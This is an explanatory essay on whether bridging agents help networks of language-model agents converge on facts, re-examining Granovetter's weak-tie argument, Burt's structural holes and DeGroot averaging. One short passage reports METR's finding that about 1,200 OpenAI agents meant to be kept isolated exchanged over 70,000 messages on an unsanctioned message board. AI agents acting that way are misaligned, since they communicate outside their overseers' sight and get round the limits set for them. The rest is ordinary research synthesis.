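# Do bridging agents help networks of AI agents agree on facts? Granovetter's weak-tie argument applied to language models

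## Networks of AI agents and the question about bridges

An AI agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions, memory and tools and can send and receive messages. Companies now run dozens or thousands of agents, and many of these pass information to one another while they work. Not every agent can reach every other directly. Agents form groups, and sometimes one agent is the only channel between two groups. Sociologists have been interested in the human version of this arrangement since 1973, when Mark Granovetter argued that news travels between social circles mainly through acquaintances. It is less clear whether an agent linking two groups helps a whole network agree on true facts, and do so sooner, partly because the agents on both sides may all run on the same model, which has no parallel among people.

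### Agents, base models and contexts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model outputs a request for a tool, such as a web search, then software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model selects the next action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same definition in its 2025 engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

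An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on. One base model can serve thousands of agents at once, since each agent is a separate run of the same program. Much of the difference between runs comes from their context, the text an agent is given when it answers, which consists of instructions, documents, memory and messages. A message from another agent is added to this text without changing the base model. An agent therefore "learns" a fact from a neighbour only in the sense that the fact is now in its context, and it can later be lost from there. For example, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

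According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, base model and scaffolding (the software that gives the model tools and memory). Two agents that share all three are in effect one agent run twice. Their answers can still differ because a model usually picks its words at random, but both agents draw from the same probabilities.

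### How agents exchange information

In many experiments, agents talk in synchronous rounds. For *AGENTSNET*, a test of coordination, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) told each agent its own name, its neighbours' names and the number of rounds to come. In every round, all agents simultaneously read what their neighbours wrote in the previous round and write new messages. Agents can see only their neighbours' messages, so a fact from further away reaches them only if the agents in between relay it, one step per round. For tasks that involve the whole network, the researchers allowed 2D + 1 rounds, where D, the diameter, is the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart.

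Agents can also meet in pairs, one conversation after another. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with 1,000 to 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. When two agents meet, each produces one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Querying live models was impractical at that size, so the researchers used tables of answer probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from four models. The sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree as a population in which any agent could meet any other. For a few word pairs, whether the agents agreed at all depended on the network's structure. These agents are settling on a convention, a choice that is right only because others make it too, so the results do not carry over to facts without further argument.

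Agents with a shared store write their findings to a common database, file or forum and read what others have left there, instead of addressing messages to one another. In an example from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, one agent searches academic literature while another reads industry reports. When the first finds an important researcher, the second can immediately look into that person's company. A finding is available to every agent as soon as it is written, but it helps only the agents that check the store.

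In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working alone found 21. This is weak evidence that the forum itself helped, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could choose where to search. The lone agents had to stay within certain directories, and in those directories the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

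### Ten agents and one bridge

A network is a set of agents and the links, or ties, through which pairs of agents exchange information. A path is a chain of links from one agent to another, and its length is the number of links in it. A group is a set of agents with many links to each other and few to anyone else.

In a simple example, ten agents form two groups of five, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5. Every pair within a group is linked, which makes ten links per group, and one more link joins A5 to B1. The network therefore has 21 of the 45 possible links. The link between A5 and B1 is a bridge, meaning the only path between two parts of the network, and A5 and B1 are the bridging agents. Of the 45 pairs of agents, 25 have one member in each group, and all 25 depend on the bridge to reach each other.

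Suppose someone now adds a link between A1 and B5. The link from A5 to B1 is then no longer a bridge in the strict sense, because a message can also travel through A1 and B5, in three steps instead of one. Network researchers call a link a local bridge if removing it leaves only a long detour between its two ends. In large networks, strict bridges between sizeable groups are probably rare, and most of what people loosely call bridges are local ones.

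Suppose group A deals with a company's suppliers and group B with its customers. All ten agents have a delivery schedule in their contexts that lists a shipment for Monday. The Monday date would be a common fact, one that every agent holds at the start, if it were still true. Then A1 reads an e-mail from the supplier saying that the shipment will come on Thursday. The Thursday date is a split fact, one that only one or a few agents hold at the start.

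If every agent passes on what it hears in synchronous rounds, A2 to A5 have the new date after one round, B1 after two, and the rest of group B after three. If A5 had read the e-mail, two rounds would have been enough. In sequential conversation, the order of talks matters. The date reaches group B if A1 tells A5 before A5 talks to B1; otherwise it stays in group A until A5 and B1 talk again. Where each group keeps its own shared store, the bridge is whichever agent can read one store and write to the other.

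### Agent networks in use

The most common arrangement in commercial products is an orchestrator with sub-agents. A lead agent splits a user's question into parts, sub-agents work on the parts in parallel, each in its own context, and the lead agent assembles the answer. Anthropic's research feature typically starts three to five sub-agents. On the company's internal test, this set-up scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent, and systems of this kind use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. 杨 (2026), in *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, a news item in the Chinese technology press, reported that Anthropic's managed service can now run up to 1,000 agents in parallel under one lead agent. The item also reported that in the company's demonstration such a system found 66 of 70 bugs planted in a program of 116,000 lines, while a single agent found between 14 and 27.

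This arrangement is a star with the lead agent at its centre. The sub-agents in Anthropic's 2025 system could not coordinate with one another, so every link is a bridge and the lead agent is the bridging agent for every pair of sub-agents. The developers' guide calls the lead agent an information bottleneck and warns that, in Anthropic's experience, critical details often get lost or summarised away after several handoffs. Exchange between agents is also not always what makes such systems better. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) found that parallel sub-agents raised the share of passed tests by only 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly drawn programming tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but with one of the models, a lone agent achieved most of that gain when a single sentence told it to examine the reference program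 first.

Moltbook, by contrast, has a network of contacts that nobody designed. It is a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that its homepage at one point showed more than 2.8 million agents and 17,900 communities. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) counted about 2.73 million interactions but only 90,704 active agents in roughly the site's first three weeks. They classified 93.5 percent of the active agents as a barely active periphery and 1,322, or 1.5 percent, as connectors.

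Some of these connectors are candidates for the role of A5. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ranked Moltbook accounts by betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others. In the ten-agent network, A5 lies on the shortest path for 20 of the 36 pairs of other agents, a score of 0.56. The top account on Moltbook, a culture magazine called FinallyOffline, scored 0.10, and the sixth only 0.018. So no single account connects the site to the degree that A5 connects its network, though a handful lie on far more than an equal share of the shortest paths.

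*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also describes tight communities on the site, which bridges could connect, but with unusually little two-way exchange. A link that carries messages only one way can be a bridge for the community that receives them while being useless to the one that sends them.

Even so, Moltbook is messy evidence. People write the agents' prompts, and Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) caution in *Let There Be Claws* that the site did little or nothing at the time to check whether an agent or a human ran an account. The data also do not show which base model each agent used, so nobody can tell from them whether a given bridge connected agents that used the same one.

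METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large exchange between agents outside any product or social site. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, according to the report. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

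### Reach, speed and truth

Whether bridging agents help is really three questions, and they can have different answers for the same network.

One question is whether the bridge lets a fact reach everyone. Without the link from A5 to B1, the date, Thursday, can never reach group B. With the link, it can, but only if A1 mentions it, A5 chooses to pass it to B1, and B1 chooses to pass it on within group B. These steps aren't automatic. Grötschla and colleagues found some agents that settled on a plan in their own reasoning and followed it to the end without telling their neighbours.

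Whether a bridge helps a fact spread faster is a separate question. With one strict bridge, there are no two speeds to compare, because without the bridge the fact never crosses. The comparison is useful when the fact could also take a longer route, or when a designer can add one link either between the groups or inside one of them. The answer also depends on how speed is measured, since a link that saves rounds may use more tokens. When conversations happen one at a time, each one across the bridge also takes the place of one elsewhere.

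Here, agents converge on a fact only when they all hold the same true fact. If A1 misreads the e-mail and tells the others Tuesday, the bridge passes on Tuesday as easily as it would the correct day. B1 might catch the error if it also saw the e-mail and judged it independently, but agents built on the same base model tend to make the same errors. In the *AGENTSNET* experiments, agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them and sometimes failed to question wrong information.

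### Agreement before the first message

Agreement is a poor measure of success for a network of AI agents, because the agents can all give the same wrong answer without exchanging any messages. In the shipment example, all ten agents wrongly give Monday as the date before A1 opens the e-mail.

Agents in different groups can agree even without a shared document. Suppose that each of ten identical agents, asked alone, gives a certain answer nine times in ten. Any agent in group A will then match any agent in group B at least 81 percent of the time, and all ten will give that answer in about 35 percent of trials, with or without a bridge. These rates are the same whether the answer is true or false.

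Real agents behave this way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", so more than a third of all possible pairs agreed. The agents could communicate, so some may have copied the name. It is harder to explain another case by copying. Several agents in a writing workshop, across several separate runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on subject matter.

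Some tests of coordination reward this sort of coincidence. In the consensus task of Grötschla and colleagues, every agent must announce 0 or 1, and the network passes if all announce the same value. Agents that all favoured 0 from the start would pass without communicating. In the leader election task, exactly one agent must answer yes, so a shared tendency to give the same answer makes success harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the weaker models in the test, solved 69 percent of the consensus tasks and 19 percent of the elections. The gap may have other causes, but it would be expected if some of the consensus passes came from a shared tendency rather than communication.

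To attribute an agreement to a bridge, an experimenter has to know what the agents would have answered without it. That means asking all ten before the first message, and running the same ten again with the link between A5 and B1 cut. An invented split fact makes this easier. If no model can have seen the delivery date in training and B4 still answers Thursday, either the date came over the bridge or B4 guessed it. When the agents can answer a question from training, a correct answer is not evidence that the information came over the bridge, and the experimenter can only find out what the link contributed by comparing the results with those from the cut network.

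## Granovetter's argument, premise by premise

The idea that bridges help information spread is much older than AI agents. Its best-known form is Granovetter's (1973) argument about friends and acquaintances. *The Strength of Weak Ties* tried to explain how the closeness of two people affects how far news travels through a whole city or profession. Parts of the argument rest on facts about human friendship, so applying it to agents requires identifying those parts.

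He did not number his steps, and he left the fourth mostly implicit, but in outline the argument is this:

1. The stronger the tie between two people, the more of their contacts they have in common.
2. If A has strong ties to both B and C, then B and C also have a tie, weak or strong.
3. A strong tie is therefore almost never a bridge.
4. People within a group mostly hold the same information.
5. New information therefore reaches a person mainly over weak ties.

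Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions drawn from the steps before them. They are still worth testing separately, because a conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is too strong.

### Why close friends share friends

Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and the services they do for each other. He did not say how to weight these, but thought it enough that most people could agree whether a given tie was strong, weak or absent. Two neighbours who only nod to each other in the street have no tie in this sense.

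The first premise is about the overlap between the ties of two people, A and B. Overlap is the share of people with a tie to either A or B, not counting A and B themselves, who have a tie to both. In the ten-agent network, where a single link joins two groups of five, A1 and A2 have an overlap of 100 percent because, apart from each other, both are linked only to A3, A4 and A5. A5 and B1 have an overlap of zero because, although they have links to all eight other agents between them, none of those agents is linked to both.

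Granovetter gave three reasons why overlap should grow with tie strength. The first is time. If A spends 60 percent of her time with B and 40 percent with C, and the two arrangements are independent, all three will be in the same place 24 percent of the time, so B and C will almost certainly meet. The second is similarity. People tend to resemble their close friends, so B and C, who both resemble A, probably resemble each other and will get on once they meet. The third is a psychological theory called cognitive balance. If C knows of B but dislikes him, C's feelings conflict with those of A, a good friend, which people find uncomfortable. All three effects are weaker when A's ties to B and C are weak.

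### From the forbidden triad to the bridge

To derive anything about large networks, Granovetter had to turn this tendency into a rule. He argued that the least likely pattern of ties among three people, A, B and C, is one in which A has strong ties to both B and C, but B and C have no tie to each other. He called this the forbidden triad and assumed, for the sake of the argument, that it never occurs.

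Granovetter admitted that this was an exaggeration and expected his results to hold to the degree that the triad is rare. His main evidence that it is rare came from James Davis, who had analysed 651 sociograms, or charts of whom the members of a group choose as friends. In 90 percent of them, the pattern of two mutual choices and one missing choice occurred less often than it would by chance.

For the third step, suppose the tie between A and B is strong, and A has another strong tie, to C. Since the forbidden triad never occurs, B and C must have a tie. A message can then go from A to B through C, so the tie between A and B is not the only path between them and is not a bridge. The same reasoning applies if B has another strong tie. A strong tie can therefore be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is unlikely except in a small group. The reasoning does not restrict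 weak ties, so all the bridges in a large network must be weak.

Strict bridges are rare in large networks, so Granovetter extended the result to local bridges. A tie is a local bridge of degree *n* if the shortest other path between its two ends has *n* steps, and *n* is greater than 2. In the ten-agent network, adding a link from A1 to B5 turns the link from A5 to B1 into a local bridge of degree 3. A strict bridge has infinite degree because there is no other path. If the forbidden triad never occurs, a strong tie also can't be a local bridge, because the detour through C takes only two steps. The exception is again a tie where neither person has another strong tie.

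In a follow-up with the same main title, *The strength of weak ties*, Granovetter (1983) described the resulting network from the point of view of one person, whom he called Ego. Ego's close friends mostly know one another and form a dense clump. Ego's acquaintances mostly don't know one another, but each has their own clump of close friends. Without weak ties, these clumps would be disconnected from each other.

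Information that spreads within a group is often redundant. If someone tells a rumour to all her close friends, and they tell all of theirs, many people hear it two or three times because they share friends. If people lose a little interest with each retelling, the rumour dies out before it spreads beyond a few groups. Granovetter noted that without this loss of interest, almost everyone would eventually hear the rumour, and weak ties would only make it travel faster.

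Granovetter had some evidence that weak ties reach further. Anatol Rapoport and William Horvath had asked 851 pupils at a junior high school in Michigan to list their eight best friends in order. Starting from small random samples, they followed only the first and second choices from pupil to pupil until no new names appeared, then did the same with the second and third choices, and so on. The first and second choices led to the fewest people and the seventh and eighth to the most. This supports the claim about overlap fairly directly, though the study shows only which pupils news could reach, since it didn't track any news as it spread.

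### What the job changers reported

Granovetter's own data came from interviews in a Boston suburb with people in professional, technical and managerial work who had recently changed jobs. He asked those who had found the job through a contact how often they were seeing that contact at the time. Of 54 people, 16.7 percent saw the contact often (at least twice a week), 55.6 percent occasionally (more than once a year but less than twice a week) and 27.8 percent rarely (once a year or less). Many of the contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. Respondents corrected him with "Not a friend, an acquaintance" so often that it gave him the idea for this part of the paper.

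The news had usually passed through few people. Of 64 people who could say where their contact had got it, 39.1 percent had heard directly from the employer and 45.3 percent through one intermediary. Only two people (3.1 percent) had heard through more than two intermediaries.

These figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The middle category is so wide that a contact seen every week would count as occasional. Donald Light raised another problem with Granovetter before publication. Most people have many more acquaintances than close friends, so most job news would come from acquaintances even if every tie were equally useful. Suppose a job changer saw ten people at least twice a week and knew ninety others. Going by the survey, the ten would supply a sixth of the jobs despite being only a tenth of the contacts, so each would be more useful, on average, than each of the ninety.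 Granovetter replied that nobody had data on how many weak and strong ties people have, and that close friends should be more motivated to help, which ought to make up for their small number.

The survey also did not measure bridging, because it did not record whether the job changer and the contact had friends in common. It recorded how often the two met, and Granovetter inferred from this that they moved in different circles.

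In setting out the theory, Granovetter cautioned that weak ties are "certainly not automatically bridges". His example was the West End of Boston, an Italian neighbourhood that had failed to organise against the urban renewal plan that destroyed it. Its residents must have had acquaintances, but he suspected they had met most of them through friends and relatives. A tie to someone met through a friend cannot be a bridge, because the friend provides a second path between the two people. He called this explanation speculation because nobody had mapped the neighbourhood's network.

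Granovetter did not mean his argument mainly for small face-to-face groups or groups inside organisations, and he assumed that ties run equally in both directions. Most deployments of AI agents are inside organisations, and many of their links run one way.

### How often bridges are weak

For decades, researchers who applied the theory seldom checked its premises. Neal (2024), in *The not-so-forbidden triad*, checked them in 56 networks from public archives, which ranged from 11 to 86,978 people and included workplaces, schools, criminal groups and online contacts. He found that the first premise holds on average, with a correlation of 0.31 between tie strength and overlap, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation ranged from slightly below zero in one workplace to 0.84 in a school.

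To test the link between strength and bridging, Neal ranked the ties in each network. He counted the strongest fifth as strong, the weakest fifth as weak and the fifth with the least overlap as bridges. This definition of a bridge is much looser than Granovetter's, but it works for any network. On average, 9 percent of strong ties were bridges and 51 percent of bridges were weak. If strength had nothing to do with bridging, both figures would be about 20 percent. So bridges tend to be weak, but some are strong, and looking only at the weak ties in these networks would miss about half the bridges.

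The 51 percent figure is weaker evidence against Granovetter than it seems. He divided ties into weak and strong, so for him "no strong tie is a bridge" and "every bridge is weak" meant the same thing. Neal's scheme also has a middle group, which contains three fifths of all ties. A bridge in that group contradicts "every bridge is weak" but not "no strong tie is a bridge".

Neal then simulated how much these exceptions matter. In each run, 1,000 pieces of information spread through a network of 100 people, who passed each piece on with a probability equal to the strength of the tie. A piece could travel at most three steps. He scored each person's access to new information as

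*I* = *N* × (*N* / *T*)

where *N* is the number of different pieces the person heard and *T* is the number of times the person heard anything. Someone who hears 40 different pieces in 100 tellings scores 40 × 0.4 = 16. Someone who hears only 30, but in 40 tellings, scores 30 × 0.75 = 22.5.

When the network fitted Granovetter's premises exactly, people with more weak bridges had better access, and people with more strong ties had worse access. After Neal changed the strength of some ties to make the network resemble the real ones, strong bridges helped considerably more than weak ones.

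That result follows partly from the simulation's assumptions. If the chance of passing something on equals the strength of the tie, a strong bridge must carry more than a weak one in the same place. The penalty for repetition also counts against strong ties inside a group. But the simulation does show that the advantage of weak ties depends on strong bridges being absent, and that ordinary human networks have enough strong bridges to remove it.

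### How much a tie carries

A weak tie may connect someone to a person with different information but carry little of it. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) centres on this problem. Bandwidth here means how much two people communicate. A bridging contact sends a higher proportion of new information but usually writes less often. If an acquaintance in another firm sends four items a week and three are new, while a close colleague sends twenty and five are new, the colleague supplies more new information, even though three quarters of what she sends is old.

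They studied the social network and e-mails of an executive recruiting firm, including the content of the messages, and found that bridging ties can bring less new information than ties within a close group. Bridging ties bring more, despite their lower bandwidth, when the information overlaps little, when contacts know about few topics and when their knowledge changes slowly. A colleague who follows many topics and learns something every day remains a source of news even to someone who shares many friends with her.

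The trade-off has social causes. People spend more time with contacts who know their other contacts, and feel more obliged to help them. Aral and Van Alstyne add that close contacts are better at knowing what to ask each other and understanding the answers. They also point to a footnote in which Granovetter himself observed that strong ties would carry much more information if it flowed in proportion to the time people spend together.

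Later work on a corporate e-mail network suggests that the answer also depends on what counts as new. According to *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, strong ties within a close group delivered more diverse and less redundant information, while weak bridging ties delivered the most unique information, meaning the information least like what a person's other contacts sent. Uniqueness is the relevant measure for a split fact, because if only the other group has the delivery date, varied messages from one's own group will not supply it.

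The low capacity of weak ties can reduce the spread of news. Suppose a woman who hears some news meets two of her contacts before it goes stale. She always tells close friends but tells acquaintances only half the time. She tells two people if all her contacts are close friends, but only 1.5 on average if half of them are acquaintances. Meetings with acquaintances replace meetings with close friends, so weak ties help overall only if the people they do reach are far enough from her other contacts in the network.

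### Two experiments with millions of users

Surveys and e-mail archives can't easily show whether one close friend told another something, because close friends often read the same things anyway. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, addressed this problem with an experiment covering 253 million Facebook users. For seven weeks in 2010, they randomly selected pairs of a user and a web link and, for some pairs, hid every friend's post of that link from the user's news feed. Users who could see the posts shared the link in 0.191 percent of cases, and those who could not in 0.025 percent, so seeing a friend's post made sharing about seven times as likely.

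Bakshy and colleagues measured tie strength by how much two users had interacted in the previous three months, for example through comments. Each strong tie had more influence than each weak one. A user who had received three comments from a friend was 2.83 times as likely to share the friend's link as a user who had received none. But users with strong ties were also more likely to share the same link when they could not see the friend's post, presumably because they had found it elsewhere. Weak ties more often brought people links they would not have found otherwise. *Rethinking Information Diversity in Networks*, Bakshy's plain-language account of the results, reports that seeing a weak tie's post made sharing nearly ten times as likely, compared with six times for a strong tie.

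Weak ties also accounted for most of the sharing overall because there were more of them. Bakshy gives a made-up example of someone with 100 weak ties and 10 strong ones. If the person shares what a weak tie posts with a probability of 15 percent, and what a strong tie posts with a probability of 50 percent, the weak ties produce 15 shares and the strong ties 5. Light had raised a very similar objection about the job survey. Weak ties can carry most of the news even if each one carries less than a strong tie would. This matters to anyone choosing which links to build, because they need to know how much one more link would add.

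LinkedIn's experiments came closer to Granovetter's original subject. The company randomly varied its "People You May Know" recommendations so that some members were shown more people with whom they shared many connections, and others were shown fewer. The tests ran in 2015 and 2019 and involved more than 20 million members. A new tie counted as leading to a job if, at least a year after the two members connected, one joined a company where the other had already been working for at least a year.

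In the raw data, strong ties appeared to lead to more jobs, but the random variation showed the opposite. When tie strength was measured by the number of messages exchanged, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job and the strongest were the least likely. When it was measured by the number of mutual connections, the chance of a job rose with the first few connections, then fell once two people shared more than about ten.

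The LinkedIn analysis treats both measures as tie strength, but they correspond to different parts of Granovetter's argument. The number of messages measures strength, while the number of mutual connections measures overlap, or how far a tie is from being a bridge. The two measures gave curves of different shapes. Ties with no mutual connections, which are the nearest to being bridges, were not the best for getting a job. The experiment cannot show why. Getting a job takes more than news of a vacancy, and a contact with no mutual connections may be less willing to recommend a stranger or may work in an unrelated field. Neal counts the LinkedIn result among findings that contradict the weak-tie prediction, while the LinkedIn paper presents it as support that calls for revisions. They can disagree because a "weak" tie can mean one with few messages or one with few mutual connections.

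### Structural holes

Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, had already stated the idea without referring to tie strength. In a 1992 book he introduced the structural hole, a gap between two people or groups who have different information and no direct contact. Someone with ties to both sides, whom sociologists call a broker, can pass information across the gap, combine what the two sides know, or withhold information. Granovetter considers weak ties useful because they are likely to be bridges, while Burt starts from the bridge, which in his account is often a weak tie but doesn't have to be.

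Burt measured this with the effective size of a person's network, which is the number of contacts minus the redundancy among them. If all ties count equally, a simplified formula is

effective size = *n* − 2*t* / *n*

where *n* is the number of contacts and *t* is the number of ties among those contacts. In the ten-agent network, A1 has four contacts, and all six possible ties among them exist, so its effective size is 4 − 12/4 = 1. Its four contacts are worth one. A5 has a fifth contact, B1, who has no tie to the others, and its effective size is 5 − 12/5 = 2.6. The formula makes no use of how often A5 and B1 exchange messages.

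Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, applied the theory to 673 managers in one company's supply chain and asked them how to improve it. Judges tended to rate brokers' ideas more highly, and brokers were also better paid. This suggests that brokerage helps managers come up with good ideas, but able managers may also attract contacts in other departments. The study also measured the quality of ideas, not whether everyone came to accept a fact.

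*On Facebook, most ties are weak* (2012) merges weak ties with bridges by defining a weak tie as one that runs between communities, however often the two people talk. In its simulation on Facebook data, deleting these ties reduced the spread of information more than deleting strong ones did. This is evidence that bridges matter, but the simulation doesn't test whether weakness in Granovetter's sense does.

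Neal asked Granovetter why he wrote about weak ties when his argument depends on bridges. An early version of the paper had been a reply to sociologists who thought city life was alienating because it consists of weak ties. One journal rejected that version, and the paper later published in another journal dropped the argument about cities but kept the focus on weak ties. Tie strength was also a convenient stand-in for bridging, because in 1973 it was difficult to find the bridges in a large network, while a survey could easily ask how often two people met. Neal now recommends that researchers measure strength and bridging separately. That advice is sound even for human networks, where the two are correlated, and for AI agents there may be no correlation to rely on.

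### Which premises hold for agents

Agents do not have friendships, so the strength of a tie between them can only mean how often and how much they communicate. Under that definition, Granovetter's reasons for expecting strongly tied people to share contacts mostly do not apply.

Granovetter's argument from time depends on people being in one place at a time. If A spends the evening with B and C visits, B and C meet. But A5 can exchange a thousand messages with B1 without B1 ever encountering A1 to A4. Each message uses tokens and takes up room in the receiver's context, which limits how many strong ties an agent can keep up but does not bring its neighbours into contact with one another. A shared forum is an exception, because two agents that both read it often will see each other's posts.

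Similarity does not bring agents together either when a developer decides who may write to whom. Even two agents with the same base model and the same instructions may have no channel between them. The discomfort of having friends who don't know each other also can't create ties when software fixes who can communicate. That discomfort might matter where agents choose their own contacts, as on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they might imitate the human habit of introducing friends to each other, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

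The forbidden triad is one of the most common patterns in commercial agent systems. In a star such as Anthropic's research system, five sub-agents make ten pairs, and each pair forms a forbidden triad with the lead agent. The five bridges are the only ties in the system, so they are also the strongest.

So the third step fails for a large class of agent networks, because the developer chooses the bridge's capacity. In the ten-agent network, the developer can limit A5 to one sentence per round across the bridge, or can have the software copy everything in A5's context to B1. Among people, a bridge's capacity depends mostly on its position. Distant contacts have less occasion and less motivation to talk, which creates the trade-off between diversity and bandwidth. A developer can avoid that trade-off by paying for the extra tokens.

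The fourth premise, that groups hold redundant information, needs to be checked for each deployment. It is a reasonable description of five agents that read the same store, but a poor one of five sub-agents that search different documents in separate contexts. In that case, a link inside the group may carry as much new information as a link to another group. The conditions Aral and Van Alstyne identified for people are also useful here. If A1 watches an inbox that receives a new e-mail every few minutes, a busy link to A1 keeps bringing new facts to A1's own group. Agents in different groups can also hold redundant information before any message arrives because they share a base model.

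The remaining claim in the fifth step is about position. A fact that only one group holds reaches the other group over a bridge, which is true by definition if the bridge is strict. The claim doesn't require the bridge to be weak. If anything, the evidence on human capacity suggests that a bridge should be as strong as the designer can practically make it, provided that the receiving agents can still find the new fact among everything else that arrives.

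An experiment on agents should therefore vary bridging and strength independently, which is hard to do with people. Suppose the ten-agent network has two links between the groups, from A5 to B1 and from A1 to B5, so that the delivery date can reach group B without A5. The experimenter can run the network with the A5–B1 link carrying one sentence per round, with it carrying A5's whole context, and with it cut. A fourth run also cuts the link but gives its tokens to the link between A4 and A5. If group B learns the date sooner with the A5–B1 link in place than in the fourth run, the advantage comes from the link's position and not from the extra messages. Comparing the one-sentence and whole-context runs shows how much the link's strength adds.

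## How a bridge changes the speed of spread and of agreement

How much time a bridge saves depends on what agents do with the messages they get. An agent that reads a new delivery date can simply adopt it, which mathematicians model as copying. An agent that reads a neighbour's guess about next month's sales will more likely move its own guess part of the way towards it, which they model as averaging. Adding a second or third bridge can make averaging several times faster while barely speeding up copying.

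### Copying a fact

When agents copy a fact, it passes in full across one link per round, and each agent that receives it keeps it. The most rounds any agent can wait for the fact is therefore the network's diameter, which is 3 in the ten-agent network, where one bridge connects A5 to B1.

Adding bridges does little to speed up copying. If each new bridge joins two agents that don't yet have one, then with two, three or four bridges, at least one agent in each group still has none, and a fact travelling between those two agents still needs three rounds. Only the fifth bridge cuts the worst case to two rounds. Group size makes no difference. Two groups of 50, fully linked inside and joined by a single bridge, also need three rounds.

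These times are minimums because they assume that every agent passes on everything immediately and that nothing gets lost. Real agents do worse. Grötschla and colleagues ran networks of 100 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash with enough rounds for any message to cross the network and come back, but the networks solved almost none of their coordination tasks.

### Averaging estimates

The usual model of averaging is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent holds a number, and in every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

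*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s number in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1. In the simplest version, an agent gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. A1 has four neighbours, so it gives each of the five numbers a weight of 1/5. A5 has five neighbours, so it gives each of the six numbers a weight of 1/6.

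If every agent can reach every other, the numbers converge on a single value unless they get stuck in a cycle. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's number will keep swapping forever. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, gives the exact condition for convergence, which is always met if every agent keeps some weight on its own number. The links don't all have to be active in every round. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) states that, roughly, the links used over any fixed number of consecutive rounds need only connect everyone when taken together. The paper offers this only as an abstract guide, because language models do not update like linear equations.

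The speed depends on the table of weights, or more exactly on one number derived from it. Some patterns of disagreement keep their shape under averaging: one round multiplies every agent's distance from the final value by the same factor. Such a factor is an eigenvalue of the table. The largest is always 1 and belongs to full agreement, which averaging leaves alone. The second largest in absolute size, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly, and after a few rounds that is nearly all the disagreement left. From then on, disagreement halves every

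ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011) describe the second eigenvalue intuitively as the extent to which a network breaks into two blocks with little interaction between them.

In the ten-agent network, the slowest pattern sets one group against the other. Measure every number as a distance from the midpoint. By symmetry, A1 to A4 are all at some distance *x*, A5 is at *y*, B1 is at −*y*, and B2 to B5 are at −*x*. One round must multiply each of these by λ:

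λ*x* = (4*x* + *y*) / 5

λ*y* = (4*x* + *y* − *y*) / 6 = 2*x* / 3

In the second line, A5's own number and B1's cancel out. Putting *y* = 2*x* / (3λ) into the first line gives

λ² − (4/5)λ − 2/15 = 0

and the larger solution is λ ≈ 0.942. Disagreement therefore halves about every 11.5 rounds. Apart from this value and the 1, all the eigenvalues lie between −0.15 and 0.14, so differences within a group mostly disappear after a round or two.

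Suppose the agents in group A all start by predicting 40 pallets and those in group B all start by predicting 20. A copied fact would reach every agent within three rounds, but after three rounds A1 to A4 still predict 38.8. After twelve rounds they predict 35.1, about halfway to the final 30. A5 is closer to the middle than the rest of group A from the first round on, because it is the only one of them that receives predictions from group B.

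The same method gives eigenvalues of 0.880 for two separate bridges and 0.667 for five, so disagreement halves in 5.4 and 1.7 rounds respectively. With five bridges, each agent in group A averages five numbers from its own group and one from the other, so (5 − 1)/6, or two thirds, of the distance between the groups remains after each round, which matches the eigenvalue. Adding the second bridge more than halves the time averaging takes, although it doesn't improve the worst case for copying.

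Group size also matters much more here. With two groups of 50 and one bridge, the eigenvalue is about 0.9992, and disagreement takes about 900 rounds to halve. This is slow because A5 gives B1 only 1/51 of its attention, and the other 49 agents in A5's group each give A5 only 1/50 of theirs.

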